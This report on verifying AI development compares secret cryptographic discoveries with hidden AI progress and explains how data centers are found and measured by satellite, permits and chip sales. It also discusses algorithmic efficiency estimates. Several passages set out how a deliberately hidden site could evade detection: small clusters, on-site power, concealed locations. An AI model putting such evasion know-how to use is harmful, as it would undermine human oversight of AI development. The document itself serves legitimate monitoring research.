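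1. The receiver chooses the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, together with the exponent 3.
2. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31.
3. The receiver uses the two primes to work out a private exponent, which here is 7. Dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original message.

An eavesdropper who could factor 33 into 3 and 11 could also work out the private exponent. Factoring takes a moment with 33 but is impractical when the product has hundreds of digits.

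Ellis and his colleagues could do all of this at a desk. It required no special materials and no noticeable amount of electricity, so satellite photographs of GCHQ's offices in Cheltenham would not have revealed it.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the concept of public-key cryptography in 1976, along with the key exchange that Williamson had found. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA. Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes. Their work made the method public but did not reveal that GCHQ already had it.

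GCHQ claimed priority only in December 1997, when it put Ellis's history of the work on the internet. (Schneier gives the date as 1 December, but Times Higher Education's *Going to War over Prime Numbers* gives 16 December.) Ellis had died a few days earlier. Outsiders had to rely largely on GCHQ's word for the dates, and *Going to War over Prime Numbers* accepted the papers only "if authentic and complete". Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to the same article. GCHQ later released two of Ellis's original papers from 1970, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*.

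### A trace in a public cipher

In the 1970s IBM also kept a cryptographic discovery secret, but used it in a cipher that anyone could examine, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). An IBM team developed DES around 1974, and the American government adopted it in 1977. It became the most widely used civilian cipher.

DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round mixes in part of a 56-bit key and then uses eight fixed tables, called S-boxes, to replace small groups of bits with others. The tables were public, but their designers did not explain how they had chosen the entries. Some people suspected that the National Security Agency (NSA), which had been involved in the design, had hidden a weakness in them.

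The explanation was a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a few chosen bits and follows what happens to the difference. Mixing in the key does not change it, because the key flips the same bits in both messages. If a and b are the two messages, k is the key and ⊕ marks the positions where two strings of bits differ, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

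The key cancels out, and only the tables make the result uncertain. If a table turns one input difference into a particular output difference unusually often, the attacker can detect the pattern by encrypting many pairs of messages and use it to work out parts of the key.

Good tables make these patterns rare, and the advantage grows with every round. If a difference has a 1 in 16 chance of following the predicted path in each round, it will follow that path through eight rounds in about one pair out of 4 billion. If better tables reduce the chance per round to 1 in 64, it will do so in only about one pair out of 280 trillion, and the attacker will need roughly 65,000 times as much data.

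Biham and Shamir (1990) first published the method in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. They could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Their attack was faster than trying all 2⁵⁶ possible keys for versions with up to 15 rounds, but the real cipher had 16. According to an encyclopedia article hosted by SolarSPELL, a digital library, the S-boxes resisted the attack much better than randomly chosen tables would have, which strongly suggested that IBM had known about it.

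Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, confirmed this shortly before Biham and Shamir's book on their attack, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, went to press. IBM had known the method in 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Coppersmith published some of the design criteria and calculated that an attacker would need more than 10¹⁵ bytes of chosen text. According to the journalist Steven Levy, the NSA had asked IBM to keep the method secret because it worked against many other ciphers.

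For more than a decade, anyone with a copy of the standard had evidence of IBM's discovery. But to recognise it, a cryptographer would have needed to know which property of the tables to measure, and that was much of the secret. Without this knowledge, some people suspected a deliberate weakness in the unexplained design, though the designers had made the cipher stronger.

### How long the secrets lasted

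| Secret | Start | First public sign or discovery | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded Soviet weapons program | 1971 | Reports of the Sverdlovsk accident, 1979 (8 years) | Pasechnik's defection, 1989 (18 years) |
| Ellis's public-key idea | 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 (6 years) | GCHQ's release, 1997 (27 years) |
| Cocks's method | 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 (4 years) | GCHQ's release, 1997 (24 years) |
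| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 (16 years) | Coppersmith's paper, 1994 (20 years) |

The accident gave outsiders an early warning, but they could not tell from it how large the program was. Pasechnik could tell them much more, but it took 18 years for a senior member to escape and talk, even though the program had tens of thousands of people. In cryptography, independent researchers made the ideas public but did not learn who had found them first until GCHQ and Coppersmith chose to disclose it.

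As with centrifuge programs, the known cases leave out any that are still secret. GCHQ or the NSA may have made other discoveries that nobody outside those agencies has repeated.

### Testing an AI idea takes chips

Like Cocks's method, a better way to train an AI model can be worked out at a desk and written down in a few pages. But Cocks could use algebra to prove that his method would decrypt a message correctly, while AI researchers usually can't prove that a new training method will improve a model. They have to train models with and without the change, often at several sizes, and compare the results. The number of chips they need for this determines whether the work could be visible from outside.

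Even a large number need not stand out, because a data center can run experiments alongside work for customers, much as Biopreparat's plants made both weapons and medicines. To learn how much of the computing goes to experiments, an observer needs records or somebody who works there.

A released AI model may also contain traces of secret methods, as DES did. Outsiders can measure how fast it runs, what it costs and what it can do. But a low price could come from a better algorithm, cheaper chips or a company's willingness to lose money. And a method that a laboratory uses only for its own research may not appear in any product.

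Rival laboratories work on many of the same problems, so they may rediscover a secret method sooner than academics rediscovered IBM's, but even a short delay could matter. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a laboratory whose algorithms are one year ahead can do the same work with about a third of the compute. With a four-year lead, like the one Cocks had over the inventors of RSA, it would need one sixty-fourth of the compute.

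## How AI data centers are found and measured, 2023–2026

AI laboratories need chips to test their ideas, and many of those chips are in data centers so large that outsiders can measure them. Since November 2025, Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, has published a free catalogue of these sites, with estimates of each one's power and computing capacity based on satellite images, planning files and company statements. It also publishes its calculations, so readers can check how it uses the fans on a roof to estimate the number of chips inside.

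### Finding a site

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media posts as the usual starting points for finding data centers. The search rarely starts with a satellite image. For example, Epoch's staff learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. They looked through images of Madison County until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land, and the buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in Ohio.

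Analysts found the Iranian plant at Natanz in much the same way, after an exile group told them where to look. Without a tip, even a very large data center may be hard to spot, because its main building has a big flat roof like a warehouse's.

Epoch recognizes data centers by three features outside the building. Cooling units have fans on top and stand on the roof or along the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, are plain rectangular boxes in rows. A substation connects the site to the grid and, in the United States, usually looks like a grey slab covered in boxes and cables. A warehouse, by contrast, has trucks and loading bays around its edges.

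Analysts date the construction by comparing images taken over months or years. Free, frequent images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite, in which each pixel is about 10 metres across, show when builders clear the land and put on a roof. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, which Epoch buys from commercial suppliers.

Permits provide some of the missing information. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and each one's capacity. The application may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Total generator capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but at the largest sites it increasingly falls short. Permits also record plans, which can change. For instance, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase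 of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

### From fans to megawatts

Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* why his team focuses on cooling. The team wants to know a site's power first, but often has little direct information about it. The chips' electricity ends up as heat, so the cooling equipment gives a rough measure of how much power the site can use.

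Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas then give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is what the servers and network equipment draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its IT power. Epoch normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others.

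One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these figures. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

Few estimates will be that close. The product specifications suggest that the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch has seen smaller errors in practice. Where it had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure, and Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But Epoch adjusted the model using the same comparison figures, so it may be less accurate on new sites.

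Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a larger error. Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers at Fairwater in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious fans outside.

Epoch therefore compares several sources where it can. For Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, it had six estimates based on the substations, cooling equipment, gas turbines and other evidence. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

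### From megawatts to chips

Epoch estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by the power needed per chip, including the chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server and the network. For many servers, it assumes that this share adds 74% to the chip's own power. A site with 174 megawatts of IT power can then run 100,000 chips that each draw 1 kilowatt. Epoch multiplies the number of chips by each chip's speed relative to an H100 to get H100-equivalents.

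Epoch AI often has to guess which type of chip a data center uses. Unless the company discloses it, Epoch infers the type from what the owner was probably buying a few months before the building opened. A wrong guess can make the compute estimate far too high or too low, because newer chips do much more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, lists the site at 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch expects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028. Power would rise by two thirds while physical compute rose about 4.5-fold, so tracking only the site's power would miss most of the growth in compute.

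### The largest sites

Epoch AI's catalogue began with 13 American sites. *AI Data Centers* counted 75 sites in August 2026, and the catalogue had 99 by late November. Together they had a capacity of 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts. Actual consumption averages about 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

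The largest site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was called xAI before SpaceX bought it.

| Site | Owner | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
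| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

New Carlisle has about a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, probably because Amazon uses its own Trainium chips.

Epoch also forecasts when sites will grow, and the dates for some of those forecasts have passed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) expected Prometheus to reach 1 gigawatt of facility power in May 2026. Six months after that date, the catalogue's figure for the site's IT power, multiplied by the usual overhead of 1.2, gave a facility power of only about 810 megawatts. Either Meta was late or Epoch has since revised its estimates.

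### Ajman and Memphis

Researchers can also use satellite images to check companies' public statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with official statements and permits for two sites. Its author had worked on Epoch's catalogue, so it isn't a fully independent check of Epoch's methods.

The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the company Khazna planned 20 data halls of 5 megawatts each. On 15 October 2024 Khazna announced that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil inside it, which supports the claim. On 21 April 2025 the company announced that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in late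 August. The Federation's study acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

Khazna had also promised that the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but the images show construction was too far behind for that. By April 2025 the company gave December 2026 as the end date for the first phase.

The second site is Colossus, an earlier xAI data center in Memphis. xAI had a permit for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but photographs from a chartered plane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. In July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12.

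The same images helped to estimate the site's power supply. The local utility had said that one new substation would provide 150 megawatts. The images show another of about the same size, which suggests a similar capacity. In May 2025 the utility confirmed that xAI had asked for another 150 megawatts. Epoch's calculation from the cooling equipment was much less precise, at about 200 to 500 megawatts for the whole site.

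Ordinary photographs become less useful once construction ends. According to the Federation's study, cars in the parking lot may be almost the only visible sign of activity, and they show only that staff are probably there.

### Thermal images

A thermal camera records infrared radiation, so it can show whether cooling equipment is releasing heat. Much of the public evidence on data centers comes from companies that sell such images and therefore have an interest in the results. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu claims that its 3.5-metre-resolution satellite images can show a site starting up days or weeks before the owner announces it. SatVu also claims to show which substations and cooling units are in use.

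In January 2026 SatVu advertised this as continuous monitoring. But it did not launch its second thermal satellite until 30 March, according to the Federation's study, and a single satellite can photograph a site only when it passes overhead. SatVu's main example, released in December (SatVu, 2025), is a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Bitcoin mines also turn large amounts of electricity into heat, so one could easily pass for an AI data center.

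*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, from another vendor, SynMax, describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt building with a reported startup date of October 2025. Thermal images showed that the rooftop cooling units were uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running. This is a plausible use of thermal imaging, because a working data center of that size would have to give off heat somewhere.

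Thermal images are less useful for determining what the chips are doing. Chips that draw a megawatt of power give off a megawatt of heat whether they are training a model or serving customers, although changes in the load over time may offer some clues.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Only a few companies sell leading AI chips, so analysts can also use sales to work out who bought the chips. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's estimates to compile a ledger of AI chips worldwide. They could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company. Another 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

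These figures appear to be H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total, which is consistent with a total of 20 million only if that total is also in H100-equivalents. The two units differ considerably, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

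Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI had located about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at particular sites. That figure comes from the first version of Epoch's catalogue, which covered about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. By 6 November 2026, Epoch put its coverage at 45%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 78%. Probably more than half of the world's capacity was therefore still missing from the catalogue, much of it at smaller sites.

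The chip sales data also has gaps. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, so the chips may not start running until months later. The Chinese total also leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers sent more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips with no known owner. They use this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100-equivalents would be about two thirds of Colossus 2. It also covers only chips with no known owner. A company in the ledger could keep some of its chips at a secret site, since analysts can identify a chip's owner more often than the building it is in.

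### How small a site can be

A search for hidden sites gets harder as they get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten rated the main physical methods at four sizes, first for an owner who makes no effort to hide and then for one who does. An H100 needs roughly 1 kilowatt in their calculation, so the sizes correspond to about 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 megawatts. (For the largest, Scher and Thiergart give about 130.)

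| Method | Owner hiding the site? | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | No | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Satellite images | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aerial images | No | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Aerial images | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Power monitoring | No | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
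| Power monitoring | Yes | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

They also considered documents and human sources, which may reveal a site that can't be found with cameras. But a small site employs fewer people and attracts less attention, so it also leaves fewer of these traces.

The satellite rating at 10 megawatts depends heavily on one image classifier, which Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It found every data center above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 megawatts. These results are consistent with a detection threshold anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The method may also be able to detect some smaller sites, because a classifier that finds half of them would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure is based on a single analysis.

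A threshold in megawatts also allows more hidden computing as chips improve. At the efficiency Epoch projects for Omaha in 2028, 10 megawatts of IT power would support about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

Electricity records can narrow the search if the utility cooperates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. An investigator would also have to rule out smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 such mines, some using up to 500 megawatts. A government could still check a list of that length one site at a time. At a threshold of 0.1 megawatts, there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers, and millions of American businesses use about that much electricity.

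A data center owner who generates power on site can stay out of the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that American policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power could make on-site generation look normal. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce electricity in the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state might be able to power even a large site in secret. But a power plant has its own signature, and the gas turbines at Colossus exposed xAI.

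Other sensors are better at checking a suspected site than at finding one. Instruments near an underground data center might pick up vibration from its cooling equipment, though the owner could dampen it. Intercepted internet traffic would probably reveal little, because during training the chips exchange most of their data over the site's internal network. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests inspecting suspicious buildings and asking suppliers of other specialised data center equipment for their records, but says that sites that are underwater, or well hidden and tightly guarded, would probably still be difficult to find.

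Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them. They could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one near the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

### Who uses the chips

For a large site in the open, an analyst can usually estimate the capacity to within a factor of two, date the construction to within a few months and often name the owner. Identifying who uses the chips is harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The terms for a particular site are often secret. Even at Omaha, where Google owns the chips, Epoch lists the company's AI laboratory, Google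 DeepMind, as the user but marks this "speculative".

Large technology companies also rent some of their chips to other companies, use some to develop their own models and use others for products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI says it is quite unclear which of these uses takes the most computing. It is therefore hard to tell from Google's total of 5 million H100-equivalents how much computing its AI researchers have.

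Knowing the user would still not show how much of the computing goes to research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. If SpaceXAI moved 10,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 from serving customers to running experiments, the change would involve less than 1% of the site's capacity, which is far smaller than the error in Epoch's estimates.

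## Faster algorithms inside known data centers, 2024–2026

Suppose Laboratory A and Laboratory B each start a year with 50,000 H100-equivalents and end it with 100,000. A improves its algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, while B improves it 12-fold. Since physical compute doubles at both, effective compute rises 6-fold at A and 24-fold at B. Satellite images would show the same expansion at both sites, another building with enough cooling for about 50 more megawatts.

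An analyst who has measured both sites well still has to assume how much their algorithms improved. If she assumes a 6-fold gain at each, one of the published estimates, she will conclude that effective compute rose 12-fold at both, which is twice the true figure for A and half the true figure for B. If the laboratories keep up their actual rates for a second year, B will have 16 times A's effective compute on the same number of chips.

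A could instead match B's first year by adding hardware. With only a 3-fold gain in efficiency, it would need to expand to 400,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw roughly 400 megawatts and be easy to detect.

### A better model from a smaller training run

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it beat the earlier GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding. Yet OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Previously, the company had used about 100 times more training compute with each full generation.

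The savings came from post-training. Developers first pre-train a model by teaching it to predict text from a very large collection, then refine it in post-training, for instance by having it attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then new post-training methods produced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of post-training matches the performance that used to require $200 million of pre-training.

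Epoch AI relied partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, to estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five and a half months. GPT-5's training run was smaller, so anyone who measured progress by training compute would have concluded that OpenAI was going backwards. Epoch expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6, because post-training compute was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total.

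OpenAI's total use of computing rose in the meantime. Its spending on research and development (R&D) compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Roughly $500 million of the 2024 amount went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. Inference cost another $1.8 billion. Final training runs therefore made up about 7% of OpenAI's combined spending on R&D compute and inference in 2024, so someone who identified every chip it used that year would mostly have been counting computing used for other work.

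These figures are rough because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, with the last quarter still a projection, and Epoch had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years. But the pattern also holds at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Final runs probably took a somewhat higher share of the actual computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

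OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Much of that spending will be visible as construction, but the buildings would look the same whether the compute was used to serve more customers, do larger training runs or run more experiments.

### DeepSeek's small cluster

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that it trained V3, a model released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 matches the H100 in operations per second but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, about an eleventh of the 30.84 million Meta used for its model.

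That is about 57 days of work on 2,048 chips. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, the cluster would have drawn around 2 megawatts, well below the 10-megawatt detection threshold for satellite images. So the cluster that trained one of the best open models of its day was probably too small to find from orbit, even for someone looking for it.

Outsiders know about the efficiency gain because DeepSeek published its methods and its chip-hours. One method, called mixture of experts, activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Another does some of the arithmetic in a less precise but faster number format. Some people doubted DeepSeek's figures, and the chip-hours leave out the experiments before the final run. DeepSeek's chief executive has also said that the company's problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips, never money, which suggests that it could have used far more than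 2,048 chips.

The comparison with Llama also overstates DeepSeek's progress if Meta's model was unusually wasteful. The 11-fold difference is between models from two companies, so it does not show an 11-fold improvement in the five months between their releases.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about 3-fold to 60-fold. The lowest comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, whose eight-month halving time equals a gain of about 3-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two similar figures: a guess of about 4-fold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3-fold that Gundlach and colleagues derived from the falling prices of open models. The agreement means less than it seems to, because a fall in prices is not the same as a fall in training compute.

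Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6-fold. A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, and most become too easy within a year or two, which makes long trends hard to measure. Ho and colleagues therefore combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

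where k is how much a model gains from extra compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by some amount in a year, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, by a factor of exp(rise in b / k). Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, and the average k was 0.168. The factor is then exp(1.77), or about 6.

The weak point is k. To measure it, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that differed only in scale, and they had enough data on only three, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The estimated gain is 4-fold a year using the LLaMA 2 models and 20-fold using the LLaMA 3.1 models. With statistical uncertainty included, the range runs from 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold.

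The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that favours halting the development of superhuman AI. Its researcher Aaron Scher picked a series of capability levels and estimated how fast the minimum compute needed to reach each one fell between 2023 and 2025. The median was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted towards the levels he trusted most was about 60-fold.

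Rohin Shah, one of Ho's co-authors, argued in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* that its method was unreliable because the results for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold. He also attributed the high averages to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher reran the numbers without them and got 16-fold and 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that part of the objection. Their views ended up fairly close. Both thought 3-fold was too low for this kind of progress, and that the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model could plausibly fall about 13-fold in a year.

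| Source | Yearly gain | Stated range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (later update) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Leading models' benchmark results |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | Best guess for all training, including post-training |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (around a best guess of 20) | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |

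The estimates in the table measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly developers can repeat something that a larger model has already done. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers (distillation) and knows from the start that the goal is achievable. Progress at the frontier is how much a leading laboratory's capabilities would rise through better algorithms if its compute stayed the same. Measuring that directly would require training a very large model with old methods, which nobody has a reason to pay for.

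Catch-up matters most for hidden data centers. At 16-fold a year, a training run that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents today would need 625 in a year. The frontier figure applies to hidden progress at a known site, and using 60-fold there would seriously exaggerate that progress.

Both kinds of estimate include more than algorithms. Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data, some of which laboratories buy, at a cost of billions of dollars. All the estimates also combine many companies. The earliest relied on the assumption that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that because of this assumption alone, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated. The 3-fold gain at Laboratory A and the 12-fold gain at Laboratory B both fall within Epoch's range of 2 to 50, so nobody could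 use the published estimates to tell the two laboratories apart.

### Noticing a change of pace

Outsiders might notice when progress speeds up, even if they can't measure its usual rate. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated data in which models suddenly began to improve twice as fast. Their method usually detected the change within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no change.

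With so many false alarms, an alert is weak evidence by itself. If an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled in speed, an alert would raise that chance only to about 23%, even if the method never missed a real acceleration. When Ho and colleagues applied the method to real models, they found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast around April 2024, just short of the factor of two they counted as a detection.

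The method also requires benchmark scores, which usually means the company has to release the model. Faster progress in the scores could come from more chips as easily as from better algorithms. Scores that accelerated while construction continued at its old pace would be better evidence of hidden progress than either observation alone.

### Small experiments and large ones

Researchers disagree about whether Laboratory B could keep speeding up without more chips if its 12-fold gain came from AI systems that do research. The answer affects what outsiders could see, because a laboratory that needs more chips has to house them somewhere.

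Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, used the original papers to estimate how much computing went into the experiments behind 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed no more hardware than the equivalent of eight H100s. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could do in a little over a day. A quarter of the innovations took hardly any computation because they were faster ways to do the same calculation, and researchers could check that the answer was the same without training a whole model.

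Eight H100s draw about 8 kilowatts. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

Barnett counted only the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each idea. He left out failed attempts and most of the later work to confirm that an idea still helps in a large model. Among innovations that took significant computation, the total needed also rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, a typical one in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, which would still draw only about a megawatt. According to its accounts, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on R&D compute outside its final training runs, which suggests that a few eight-chip servers are not enough for this research.

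*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, provides the main evidence that efficiency gains from better algorithms depend on scale. It compares a modern Transformer with the older LSTM at different sizes. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extended to 10^23 FLOP, the gain exceeds 20,000-fold. Nearly all of it comes from the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which improve efficiency more as training runs grow.

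If this is right, part of what analysts have measured as algorithmic progress came from building larger data centers, since each larger training run got more out of the same ideas. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips would not get that part. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figure for 10^23 depends on the trend continuing over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute. Epoch also notes that capabilities improved in the year before it wrote without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains from scale.

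Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, training a model on human ratings of its answers works well on larger models but would probably have been wasted on GPT-2, a weak model from 2019. A laboratory that ran only small experiments would therefore adopt some bad ideas and reject some good ones.

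### The case for acceleration on fixed hardware

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that progress could keep accelerating without new chips. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a company could use the chips that train a leading model today to run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards. Once those copies can do all the work of AI researchers, the paper argues, they could make the software more efficient, which would let the same chips run more copies. The additional copies could then improve the software further.

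Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. In Forethought's simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double efficiency. After two months there are two researchers on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, and later doublings come sooner and sooner. Progress holds steady if it takes four papers, with each doubling requiring twice as much work as the one before.

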